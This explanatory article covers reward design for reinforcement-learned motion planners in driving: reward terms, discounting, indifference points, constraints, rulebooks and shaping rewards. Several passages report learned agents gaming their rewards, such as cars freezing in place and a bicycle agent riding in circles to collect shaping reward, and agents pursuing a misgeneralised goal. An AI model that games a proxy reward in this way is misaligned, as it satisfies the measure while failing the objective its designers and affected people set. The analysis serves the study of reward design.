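# Reward design for learned motion planners in driving and robot navigation

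## How a reward function trains a motion planner

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car or mobile robot that chooses its path and speed over the next few seconds. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, as rules and search procedures, but many now train them instead. In one method, reinforcement learning, the planner acts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores each step or planned path. A training algorithm then adjusts the planner to raise its scores. The planner learns what the designers want, such as reaching the destination, hitting nobody and not making passengers ill, only through these scores, so a mistake in the reward function can lead to bad driving.

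### One left turn, written out

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) used a traffic simulator to train a planner to turn left across traffic at a junction without signals. Researchers still test planners on this kind of turn. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, uses an unprotected left turn as its opening scenario. The 2017 version is simple enough to describe in full.

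Time runs in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each decision, the planner receives a *state*, a description of the current situation. Here the state is a grid of 18 by 26 cells, seen from above, that records where the other cars are, which way they point and how fast they move. The planner then chooses an *action*, which is either to wait for one, two, four or eight steps or to go. "Go" is final, because the car then drives across on a fixed path. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions, in this case a neural network. The *reward* is +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. A trial ends after 100 steps, or 20 seconds, if the car is still waiting.

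The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole trip. Some simple arithmetic on this reward function gives:

| What the car does | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely after 5.2 seconds | 26 | 1 − 0.26 = +0.74 |
| Waits two seconds longer, then crosses safely | 36 | 1 − 0.36 = +0.64 |
| Collides after 4 seconds | 20 | −10 − 0.20 = −10.20 |
| Waits until time runs out | 100 | −1.00 |

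Traffic is random, so the same policy earns different returns on different trips, and the goal of training is to maximise the average. Isele and colleagues did this with Q-learning. Their network estimates the return from each available action. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the network's highest estimate for the next state. Over many trials, the −10 for a crash lowers the estimates for earlier actions, back to the badly timed "go" that caused it. After 250,000 simulated trials, the planner crossed successfully in 99.99% of tests, in 5.24 seconds on average. A hand-written rule based on time to collision took 6.97 seconds but never crashed, while the learned planner occasionally did.

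Many newer planners learn by comparing candidate paths for the same scene. The training algorithm samples several paths, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the planner learns almost nothing when all the candidates score about the same. Such similar scores are common in routine traffic.

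Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change how policies rank, so a reward's size matters only relative to the others. *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2020) gave another left-turn planner a reward of 4,000,000 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 4,000,000 for coming closer to another vehicle than a set safe distance. That penalty equals the reward, whereas Isele and colleagues made the collision penalty ten times the reward for completing a turn.

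### Discounting

The table adds rewards at face value. Most training algorithms give later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here G is the return, r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, G is the plain sum of the rewards.

A discount factor of 0.99 compounds at every step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward one second away keeps about 90% of its weight, one ten seconds away keeps about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100), and one a minute away keeps about 0.24%. A collision penalty of −10 therefore weighs about −3.7 in the present decision if the crash is ten seconds ahead, and about −0.02 if it is a minute ahead. These weights also depend on step length. With the 0.2-second steps of the left-turn planner, the same discount factor would leave about 60% at ten seconds.

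Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite on tasks with no natural end, and it makes learning more stable. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat it as an aid to learning, not as part of the definition of a good drive. They judge reward functions by the undiscounted sum, which is the usual view for trips with a definite end. On that view, a planner trained with heavy discounting is solving a slightly different problem from the one its designers set.

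### What comes out of the planner, and when the scoring happens

Waiting or going is a choice of manoeuvre. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) finds reinforcement learning at two further levels: planners that output a trajectory (a path with timing) and planners that directly output steering, acceleration and braking. The level affects what a reward can sensibly score. For example, a reward on the manoeuvre can't correct jerky steering if a separate controller does the steering.

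Engineers who build planners by hand usually speak of cost, which the planner minimises. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so a cost of 10 for a collision is equivalent to a reward of −10. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore note that the weaknesses they find in reward functions also apply to the objective functions of conventional planners.

The timing of the scoring makes a bigger practical difference. The left-turn reward does its work during training only. On the road the network picks the action it has learned to rate highest, and nobody computes a reward. A conventional planner searches over its cost while driving, comparing many possible paths and taking the cheapest. Learned planners can do something similar. In the scheme that Yang and colleagues call test-time refinement, a fixed policy proposes a set of paths and a separate scorer picks the best:

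y* = the candidate y with the highest score v(o, y)

where o is what the vehicle currently observes. The scorer cannot rescue a policy that proposes only poor paths. On the other hand, engineers can correct a bad run-time score by editing it, whereas a bad training reward has already shaped the network and they must train again. A training reward can also draw on facts that only a simulator knows, such as whether a collision really followed; a run-time score has to work from the car's own sensors and predictions.

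### Copying drivers and learning from consequences

Most driving models begin with imitation learning, which needs no reward, rather than reinforcement learning. The training set pairs recorded observations with what an expert driver did next, and the algorithm reduces the average gap between the planner's output and the expert's actions. *DriveMLP* (2026) attributes the dominance of imitation learning to how well it scales with large datasets of human driving.

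When a planner trained by imitation drifts slightly off the lane centre, it reaches a situation that the recordings hardly cover, because good drivers seldom drift. Its next output is then a little worse, and these small errors can build up until the car leaves the road. The imitation loss is also a crude measure of error. Yang and colleagues describe two paths equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking and acceleration, for which the loss can be the same.

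*Open-loop evaluation* takes a recorded scene, asks the planner for one path and scores it. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets the planner act, observe what happened and plan again, repeatedly, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces later. Training can be open-loop or closed-loop in the same sense. Some tests look more closed-loop than they are. The first version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, rolls a single plan forward for a few seconds while the surrounding traffic doesn't react, and Yang and colleagues class it as open-loop for that reason.

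A planner can do well in one setting and badly in the other. *DriveMLP* cites a model that lost nearly ten percentage points of closed-loop performance when it received extra data about the car's own motion. A plausible reason is that the car's present motion predicts its next motion so well in recordings that the network relies on it and gives too little weight to the road.

Closed-loop reinforcement learning addresses these problems directly, because training exposes the planner to the results of its own errors and the reward can cover things that no recording labels. But it needs a simulator and a reward function, and a planner that starts from random behaviour spends a lot of time crashing. It is therefore now common to train a competent driver by imitation first, then improve it with reinforcement learning, a stage known as post-training. This second stage often includes a penalty for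 straying far from the imitation-trained policy, which limits how far the reward can move the driving away from that of the recorded experts. Other designs divide the task between the two methods. *PerlAD* (2026), for example, uses imitation for the shape of the path and reinforcement learning for the speed along it.

Post-training rewards can be very simple. In its 2026 guide to improving its Alpamayo driving models in simulation, NVIDIA suggests starting with four terms: +1 times progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road, and −0.01 times the distance from a reference path. Isele and colleagues used the same collision penalty nine years earlier.

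Reinforcement learning can still be open-loop, meaning that it rewards single planned paths without feeding the resulting motion back to the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares several ways of post-training the same imitation-trained planner. After open-loop training, the planner succeeded in 78.1% of closed-loop tests, below the 82.2% of the originally released version. When training also fed the car's own motion back to the planner, success rose to 95.2%. The open-loop version had learned paths with an offset, which the car repeated each time it replanned. Feeding back newly generated camera images as well gave 93.0%, so most of the gain came from the motion alone.

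### Three causes of bad driving

When a trained planner does something its designers dislike, the reward is only one possible cause, so changing the reward weights may not fix the problem.

The *true objective* is what the designers and others affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A reward function is almost always a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for that objective. The left-turn reward has terms for time and collisions but none for the comfort of the driver in the next car. Isele and colleagues found that their planner learned to pull in very close behind passing vehicles. Leaving one second earlier saves five steps and adds 0.05 to the return, and the reward function has no penalty for pulling in close to offset that gain.

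Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when a planner scores highly on the proxy reward but does badly on the true objective. Knox and colleagues consider both terms unfair to the learner, which has correctly optimised a flawed function. It is debatable whether the tight left turn deserves the label. Isele and colleagues said they would not drive that way themselves, but they thought it a useful tactic in dense traffic as long as the planner did not overdo it.

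Training can also fail to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers on nine-second scenes from real traffic, with +1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. They warn that cars may learn to freeze with these rewards. Early on, the cars move at random and hit road edges far more often than they reach goals, so the algorithm learns to predict penalties for any movement and makes acceleration less likely. Yet a frozen car earns 0, while a car that reaches its goal without incident earns about 0.40 after discounting at 0.99 per step, even if it arrives at the very end of the nine seconds. The paper's remedy is to make the cars explore more in early training, without changing the reward.

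The remaining cause is poor generalisation: the policy does well in the scenes it trained on and badly in new ones. In a separate experiment with shorter training, Isele and colleagues took a planner that had learned the single-lane left turn, where it succeeded 96.3% of the time, and put it unchanged at a turn across two lanes. Success fell to 76.3%. A planner trained on the two-lane turn with the same reward reached 91.7%, so the reward was good enough for that junction. Cornelisse and colleagues saw a steeper drop when they moved goals from in front of the cars to behind them in 13 test scenes. The share of cars reaching their goals went from 100% to 53.5%, and fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes brought it back to 100%. (That last figure shows how fast the cars learned the 13 scenes; it is no evidence about a fourteenth.)

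Generalisation failures can be hard to recognise because a policy may remain skilful in a new scene but pursue the wrong objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. If nearly every goal in training lies ahead, "drive forward along the road" and "drive to the goal" earn nearly the same return, so training does little to favour one over the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that such failures may be worse than incompetence because a capable system can get further in pursuing the wrong objective. The cars with goals behind them could have failed through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong objective, and the success rates alone do not show which.

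Bad behaviour is the reward function's fault only if the reward function favours it, and Knox and colleagues describe a way to check. They compare the return of the drive that contains the bad behaviour with the return of a version changed as little as possible to remove it. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward function is at fault, and longer training or a better algorithm will tend to entrench the behaviour. If the altered drive has the higher return, the next thing to check is the training. Bad behaviour that already appears in the training scenes suggests that optimisation fell short, while behaviour that appears only in new scenes suggests that the planner generalises poorly.

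The wanted drive in this comparison has to be one that a competent policy would produce. A half-trained left-turn planner that crashes in half its attempts would earn about −4.7 on average by attempting the turn and −1.00 by waiting until time runs out, so freezing raises its return at that stage. A competent planner earns +0.74 from the same reward function. Knox and colleagues describe this as a local optimum of not moving and suggest a better starting policy as one way to escape it. Imitation learning now supplies such a policy, among other things.

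Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that eight of them used shaping rewards, which are extra rewards added to make learning easier. Only three of those eight reported return. Most compared their trained planners by other measures, such as how often they collided. Without the return, a reader cannot tell how many of the collisions came from the reward function and how many from incomplete training.

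## Putting numbers on good and bad driving

Comparing the returns of two drives is only useful if the reward function measures the right things and weighs them sensibly. Researchers broadly agree on what a driving reward should cover but disagree about the formulas. Most researchers add the results together, which determines how much reward from other terms can offset a crash, even if nobody chose that tradeoff deliberately.

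### What the terms measure

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Effects on people outside the car could be a fifth category, but designers usually treat them as part of safety or leave them out. Typical terms look like this:

| Category | Typical term for one time step |
|---|---|
| Safety | −x for a collision, otherwise 0 |
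| Progress | distance covered along the route ÷ greatest distance possible in one step |
| Comfort | −⅓ × (acceleration + steering rate + jerk), each as a fraction of its maximum |
| Traffic rules | −1 if the car breaks a rule, otherwise 0 |
| Effects on others | −(kinetic energy transferred to human bodies) |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. The formulas for progress, comfort and traffic rules come from *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), which follows up on the review and proposes its own reward function. The last formula comes from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), written at the self-driving car company nuTonomy.

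A flat collision penalty is the same for a bumper scraped at walking pace as for a pedestrian hit at full speed. Some designers therefore scale the penalty with speed, but by very different amounts. One formula in the 2024 review is −x(v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed. With v in metres per second, a collision at 14 (about 50 km/h) is penalised 44 times as heavily as one at 2. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses −C(1 + 0.1v), which makes the penalty for the faster collision only twice as large.

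Even a well-scaled collision penalty does not apply to near misses, so a path that clears a cyclist by ten centimetres scores the same as one that leaves two metres. A common addition is a penalty based on time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. When that time falls below a threshold, the penalty is 1 divided by the time. A vehicle closing on a car 20 metres ahead at 5 metres per second has four seconds left and receives a penalty of 0.25. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is 0.5.

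The review recommends measuring progress as distance along the route. A reward for speed or distance travelled is just as high when the car is heading away from its destination, and a reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the destination fails wherever the road bends. The review also criticises rewards for holding a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit, because they ignore weather and traffic.

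The way a traffic violation is scored can change which of two cars counts as worse. Suppose one car spends 10 seconds at 55 km/h where the limit is 45, and another spends 5 seconds at 75. A yes-or-no measure gives both cars a score of 1. Counting seconds above the limit gives 10 and 5, so the first car is worse. Censi and colleagues also suggest multiplying the time by the largest excess speed, which gives 100 and 150 and makes the second car worse. They favour graded measures because a car sometimes has to break a rule for a good reason, and should then break it as little as possible.

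Comfort has no agreed measure. The industry standard concerns vibration reaching the passenger's spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, which a robotaxi has no data on. Nine of the works in the 2024 review have no comfort term. Two others penalise hard braking, although a car should brake hard when a child runs into the road.

### Whose list, and for which road

Knox and colleagues emphasise that driving has many stakeholders with conflicting interests. A late passenger wants speed, one who gets carsick wants gentle corners, and a cyclist alongside wants room. Residents care about noise, the owner pays for fuel, and the manufacturer worries about liability. No measurement can settle how to weigh one person's time against another's fright. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* postpones the choice by drawing the penalty weights at random during training, with the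 collision weight between 0 and 1, and conditioning the policy on them. One network then covers many sets of preferences, but someone still has to pick a set before the car drives.

Local customs also make driving harder to score. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. A planner that never allows for this will surprise drivers in Boston, but making the turn elsewhere may cause a crash. Censi and colleagues suggest using local driving data to learn minor quantities, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle, and ranking fixed safety rules above them.

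Designers differ on whether to penalise a car for not stopping at a stop sign. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* has no penalty for crossing a stop line, because its designers want the car to stop there only when it has to yield to someone. *MindDrive* (2025), which post-trains a driving model in simulation, penalises failing to obey a stop sign and reports that this penalty significantly improved overall performance. The two results are compatible because the projects wanted different behaviour, but a planner's score for rule-following depends on whose version of the rules the test uses.

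A planner has no direct incentive to improve anything that its reward terms leave out. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tabulates the reward terms in papers that use CARLA, a popular driving simulator. By a count of its references, 72 papers penalise collisions, 7 penalise traffic infractions and 4 penalise jerk. Its list of rarer terms includes time headway and driving on the pavement, but not fuel or noise. The 2024 review likewise found that designers consistently ignored fuel and other costs. Some omissions do little harm because another term has a similar effect. For example, 21 of the CARLA papers include a penalty on abrupt steering, which also discourages some of the motion that a jerk penalty would.

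A list of reward terms can also count the same thing twice. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for each metre of progress and, separately, 0.1 times the speed in metres per second at every 0.1-second step. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so both terms reward distance travelled. A car at 10 metres per second covers one metre per step and receives 1 from each term. If the designer believes a metre is worth 1 when it is worth 2, the collision penalty, measured in metres of progress, is half as large as intended. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has separate speed and progress rewards of this kind, though with different formulas.

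Knox and colleagues' checks for a reward function include looking for missing and redundant attributes. Overlap between attributes is sometimes deliberate, and it does no harm if the designer accounts for it when setting the weights. In their 2025 reward function, Abouelazm and colleagues leave short following distance out of the comfort term because the risk term already covers it, although some researchers count it as a source of discomfort.

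### What a weighted sum implies

The usual way to combine the terms is

r = w₁ · safety + w₂ · progress + w₃ · comfort + w₄ · rules

where each w is a weight. Thirteen of the works in the 2024 review use a plain sum without explicit weights, in which case the size of each term does the weighting. Others tune the weights by hand or estimate them from recorded driving.

A sum lets any term compensate for any other, so enough progress can always pay for a crash. Knox and colleagues have a method for finding out how much is enough. Suppose that a planner earns +1 per kilometre and loses C for a crash, that a trip is L kilometres long, and that staying parked earns 0. A successful trip then earns L, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns L/2 − C. Let p be the probability that the planner completes the trip. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

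G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

0 = pL + (1 − p)(L/2 − C)

Moving the penalty to the other side gives

(1 − p)C = pL + (1 − p)L/2

The right-hand side is the average distance driven per trip, and (1 − p) is the average number of crashes per trip. C is the first divided by the second, so it is the number of kilometres per crash. This is the *indifference point*, the collision rate at which the reward function scores driving and staying parked equally.

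If a planner earns +1 per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, driving scores higher than staying parked unless the car crashes at least once every 100 kilometres. At that rate, nearly one 10-kilometre trip in ten would end in a crash. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash needs a penalty of a million. If the planner instead earns +1 per metre, a penalty of 100 means the threshold is one crash every 100 metres.

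The indifference point shows the rate at which the planner trades safety for progress when it can't have both. Suppose C is 100 and a planner covers 50 kilometres in an hour. Driving 2% slower loses one kilometre, or 1 point, so it raises the expected return only if it lowers the chance of a crash during that hour by more than one percentage point. The indifference point does not predict how often the trained planner will crash, because each crash lowers the return and a planner that can avoid crashes with little loss of progress will learn to do so.

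Penalties for lost time make matters worse, because waiting then lowers the total reward as well. If trials of the left-turn planner of Isele and colleagues had no time limit, its small penalty per step would add up to the crash penalty after 200 seconds of waiting. A person stuck behind a broken-down lorry for four minutes is annoyed but doesn't consider the wait worse than a crash.

### Crash halfway or stay parked

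Knox and colleagues used this idea to test published reward functions. They took ten papers from leading conferences and journals and wrote out each reward function in a standard form. They then compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they tested gave the crash a higher return. The one published with CARLA adds 1,000 for each kilometre of progress towards the goal and subtracts very little for collision damage. It gives 501 for the crash and 0 for staying parked.

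For those seven, parking is never the better choice on this trip, however high the crash rate, because even a certain crash earns more than parking. The researchers also calculated indifference points and compared them with an estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine reward functions requires a lower crash rate than that for driving to score higher than staying parked.

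The obvious remedy is a much larger crash penalty. The standard objection is that heavy penalties teach a car early in training to stay still. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a failure of training and should be fixed by changing the training. Lowering the penalty may get the car moving, but it does so by changing what counts as good driving. Staying parked is also the correct behavior if the best available policy crashes too often.

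Experiments offer some support to each side. *DriveMind* (2025) compared a range of reward functions on the same networks, and planners trained with only a collision penalty settled at near-zero speed. That result is weak evidence about heavy penalties, because standing still is the best policy when moving earns no reward. A richer reward function in the same comparison also rewarded forward driving but put its heaviest penalty on collisions. It produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving, which fits the objection better. *MindDrive* started from a planner trained by imitation, as Knox and colleagues would recommend. Adding a collision penalty raised the success rate by a small amount, 1.4%, with no sign of freezing.

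A crash penalty of a million may correctly reflect the designers' preference and still be a poor signal to learn from. A planner that crashes once per million kilometres will probably not crash at all in 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving, and if it does crash, that one penalty will outweigh all the other rewards in the batch.

The field has changed a good deal since the 2021 survey. The reviews of 2024 and 2025 list reward terms but don't repeat the crash-versus-idle test, which is easy to apply to newer reward functions. The last column of the table below shows the highest crash probability at which attempting the trip still earns more on average than staying put.

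| Reward function | Stay put | Succeed | Crash | Highest crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, Isele and colleagues | −1.00 | +0.74 | −10.20 | 16% |
| Simulated traffic, Cornelisse and colleagues | 0 | +1 | −0.75 | 57% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a vehicle | 0 | +25 | −10 | 71% |
| The same, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | +25 | −15 | 63% |

The last two rows leave out smaller rewards for speed and progress. In every row a crash earns less than staying put, so all the rewards pass the simple ordering test, but they all allow crash rates that no regulator would accept. The planners may crash far less often than these figures allow, as the left-turn planner did in its tests. The ethics-aware planner uses safe reinforcement learning, which also usually controls risk by means other than the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues were building simulated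 road users rather than a car for public roads, and they let a car continue after a collision. A car that hits something once and still reaches its goal therefore earns +0.25, more than a car that stays put.

The test doesn't suit every task. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trains a car to recover from a skid, with +50 for regaining grip and −50 for hitting an obstacle, leaving the road or spinning. The equal sizes are less worrying than they look because a skidding car can't choose to stay parked. Eleven of the papers listed in the CARLA review end a trial when the car has stood still for too long, so the value of idling depends on that cut-off as well as on the reward function.

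Recent papers check reward functions more systematically. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, which extends the crash-versus-idle comparison to many cases. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a small state machine and uses verification software to look for violations of stated properties, such as the requirement that no reward increase once the situation has become unsafe.

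### Multiplying terms and setting limits

Some reward functions multiply terms instead of only adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds, with

reward per step = progress × (product of six quality factors) − penalties

The factors cover staying on the road, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. Each lies between 0.1 and 1, except comfort, which never falls below 0.5. A car with progress of 0.8, speed and lane position factors of 0.5, and all other factors at 1 receives a reward of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the car collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre, the whole chunk receives −5, regardless of any progress the car made earlier in it.

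This form stops a planner from making up for dangerous driving with a little extra comfort. Its weakness is that the factors never reach zero, so bad driving earns less than good driving but always more than standing still, unless one of the separate penalties applies. Once progress is zero, the factors have no effect, so they give no guidance about where or how to stop. The separate penalties also cover leaving the road and time to collision, which the factors already count.

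A more thorough departure from the sum is to take crashes out of the reward and set a limit on them:

maximise the average return, subject to average crashes per trip ≤ d

Training algorithms usually handle such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda), which acts as an adjustable penalty. The planner maximises

average return − λ × (average crashes − d)

while the algorithm keeps updating the multiplier:

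new λ = max(0, λ + η × (crashes observed − d))

where η (eta) sets the size of each adjustment. If the planner crashes more often than the limit allows, λ rises and safety counts for more in the next round of training. If it stays well within the limit, λ falls and progress counts for more. The CARLA review describes a planner by Jia and colleagues that enforces safety limits with a Lagrangian formulation of this kind.

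The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, because training finds it. With a reward of +1 per kilometre, the penalty is λ, which corresponds to C in the earlier calculation. The designer has to choose d instead, but regulators and the public can at least understand that number and argue about it.

However, the method depends on being able to measure crashes. Suppose the limit is one crash per 10,000 trips and the algorithm updates λ after every 1,000 trips. A planner exactly at the limit will have no crashes in about nine batches out of ten, so λ drifts down, then jumps when a crash occurs. Counting near misses gives a steadier signal, but then the limit applies to a proxy for crashes. The limit also applies only to the average across trips, so a planner could meet it even if all its crashes happened at school crossings.

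### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues replace weights with priorities. In their system each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if the following holds:

for every rule that x violates more than y does, some higher-ranked rule is violated more by y than by x

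When the ranking is complete, this means comparing drives on the most important rule first and using the next rule only to break ties, as in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order.

Their example is a car with an obstacle partly blocking its lane and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
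| a | yes | yes | no | shortest |
| b | no | yes | no | second shortest |
| c | no | no | yes | second longest |
| d | no | no | yes | longest |

Suppose getting past the obstacle ranks highest and path length lowest, with no ranking between clearance and lane-keeping. Path a is the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. The rulebook leaves the choice between b and c open. If lane-keeping ranks above clearance, the full order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and if clearance ranks higher it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on their planner, and the car squeezed past inside its lane with the first order and crossed the line with the second.

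An experiment with an unavoidable collision shows how the ranking of rules can change what a planner does. The planner, travelling at 9.5 metres per second, was made to register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first case.

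Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not decide whether that is acceptable. They want national or global regulation, after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. They put human safety first but regard the order of the other groups of rules as open to discussion. Their own system used about 15 rules, and they estimated that about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, would be needed to cover Massachusetts or Singapore fully.

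Under a strict ranking, the slightest gain on a higher rule justifies any loss on a lower one. If the top rule is to minimise the risk of a collision, a parked car scores best, because any movement adds some risk. Designers can avoid this with thresholds. The clearance rule in the nuTonomy experiments is max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the gap and C₀ the desired gap, so the rule has no effect once the gap reaches C₀. But C₀ is another number that somebody has to choose. The 2024 review makes the same criticism of a planner that learned four ranked goals, each with its own hand-set threshold.

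A rulebook can still use weights among rules of the same rank. The simplest way to combine two equally important rules into one is to add them with weights. Censi and colleagues did this for a lane change near a junction, with one penalty for changing lanes too late and another for turning sharply. The path changed with the weight on the turning penalty.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, since most algorithms need a single number to maximise. One solution in the CARLA review trains separate networks for safety and speed and uses a threshold on the safety network's estimate to decide which one acts. The 2025 reward function of Abouelazm and colleagues turns the ranking back into a weighted sum. Each level counts for a quarter as much as the one above, so progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. Rulebooks usually put progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues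 put it near the top because they expect a planner to stay still if its reward for progress is too small.

### Scoring risk before a crash

Abouelazm and colleagues also try to make safety easier to learn. Their penalty for risk starts well before a collision and grows as the car gets closer to another road user or an obstacle. Along a single direction, it has the form

penalty = [(g / r)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴

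where g is the gap remaining before contact and r is the gap that the designers want. With r at 2 metres, the penalty is 1 at the point of contact, 0.78 at one metre, 0.06 at two metres and almost nothing at four. The full version combines the gaps ahead and to the side, and changes the balance between them according to whether the vehicles are following, meeting or crossing.

This fixed gap is only half of the term. The other half depends on speed and follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe distances in the worst case. For a car following another, the desired gap is

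r = distance covered while reacting + own braking distance − leader's braking distance

The calculation assumes that the following car accelerates as hard as it can for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently, while the leader brakes as hard as it can. With the published settings and both cars at 6 metres per second, the desired gap is about 7.4 metres; for a stationary obstacle, it is 9.7 metres. At junctions, the design uses time to collision instead.

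Abouelazm and colleagues tested the risk term by training planners with and without it, then running them at simulated junctions that had no traffic signals and weren't used in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles present as a share of the maximum.

| | Half density, no risk term | Half density, with risk term | Full density, no risk term | Full density, with risk term |
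|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 64.0% | 73.1% | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Collision | 35.5% | 19.6% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Off the road | 0.2% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by more than a third in both conditions, and average speed hardly changed, so the planner did not avoid collisions simply by driving slowly. But it left the road much more often. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping safe distances and completing the task. The form of the reward suggests a more specific cause. The risk term discourages the car from approaching other vehicles well before contact, but no comparable term discourages it from approaching the edge of the road, and the large penalty for leaving the road applies only once it has left. Swerving away from another car therefore reduces the risk penalty immediately, while the off-road penalty comes later, if at all.

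The same reward function shows how hard it is to remove the crash-versus-wait problem completely. Its designers knew of the problem and deliberately set no penalty for running out of time. But the driving-style term penalises any departure from a desired speed of 4 metres per second, so a stationary car loses 0.125 at every step under the published weights. The collision penalty is between 25 and 50, depending on speed. Without discounting, a car that waits for 200 steps therefore loses 25, as much as in the gentlest possible crash.

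## Rewards added to guide learning, and how planners exploit them

Abouelazm and colleagues designed a risk penalty that gives a planner feedback well before a collision. Designers often add such guidance, known as shaping rewards, because the events they care about most come late or rarely. A trip has only one arrival, for example, and an untrained planner hardly ever gets that far. Shaping rewards can speed up learning a great deal, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Some planners have learned to collect these rewards without doing the task.

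### Why a reward at the destination is hard to learn from

Suppose a car earns +1 for reaching its destination and 0 for everything else. The route passes ten junctions with three exits each, and the untrained planner chooses exits at random. It will take all ten correct exits about once in 59,000 trips, or once in 3.5 billion if there are twenty junctions. Every other trip earns 0, so the training algorithm has no basis for ranking those trips.

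Even when a planner completes its first trip, a single reward at the end doesn't show which decisions mattered, and ten minutes of driving at ten decisions a second involves 6,000 of them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), illustrates it with a simulated rider that turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and falls over. The penalty comes after the last movement, even though the first may have caused the fall. The penalty is also a single number, so it doesn't show what the rider should have done instead, which might be to turn less or to turn much harder.

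The learning program learned to balance a bicycle from that penalty alone. It received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast each was changing, and it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. In the first 151 attempts, the longest ride was 7 metres. After about 500 falls on average, the program could keep the bicycle upright for 1,000 seconds, and Randløv then ended the training. A bad rider falls within seconds, so each penalty arrives soon after the movements that caused it.

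Riding a bicycle to a particular place is much harder than just balancing it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave their program both tasks at once. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres away, much too far for an untrained program to reach by chance.

### Riding in circles

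Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their bicycle-riding agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing none on the other half.

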